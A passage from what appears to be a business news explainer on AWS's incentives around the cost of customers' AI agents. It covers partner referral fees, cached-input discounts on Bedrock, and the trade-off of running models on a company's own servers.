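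AWS would lose $7,200 a month in sales. If AWS paid a partner 5 percent of attributed revenue, the partner would lose only $360 a month, and WWT could easily charge more than that for the advice.

However, AWS also has reasons to keep customers' bills down. It gives them a 90 percent discount on input that a GPT-5.6 model on Bedrock has recently processed. If three quarters of an agent's input is the same instructions every time, the discount can cut the agent's input costs by about two thirds. A retailer shocked by its first bills might switch the agent off, and AWS would then lose the remaining $2,800 as well. If the agent costs less to run, the retailer may build several more.

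AWS's interests differ more from the customer's when the customer saves money by leaving its cloud. Sharan Gurunathan, a vice president at Presidio, told Haranas that he expects smaller models to become more important on devices outside the data center and to give companies another way to manage their AI costs. AWS's Ergo model is far too large for most such devices, but customers can download it and run it in their own data centers. AWS would still earn money from every message if the retailer ran Ergo on Bedrock, but none if the retailer ran it on its own servers.

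A customer can test a partner's cost advice by asking for the price of the current model, a smaller model on Bedrock and a model run on the customer's own machines. The last price should include the staff needed to run those machines, who could easily cost a small retailer more than the tokens.
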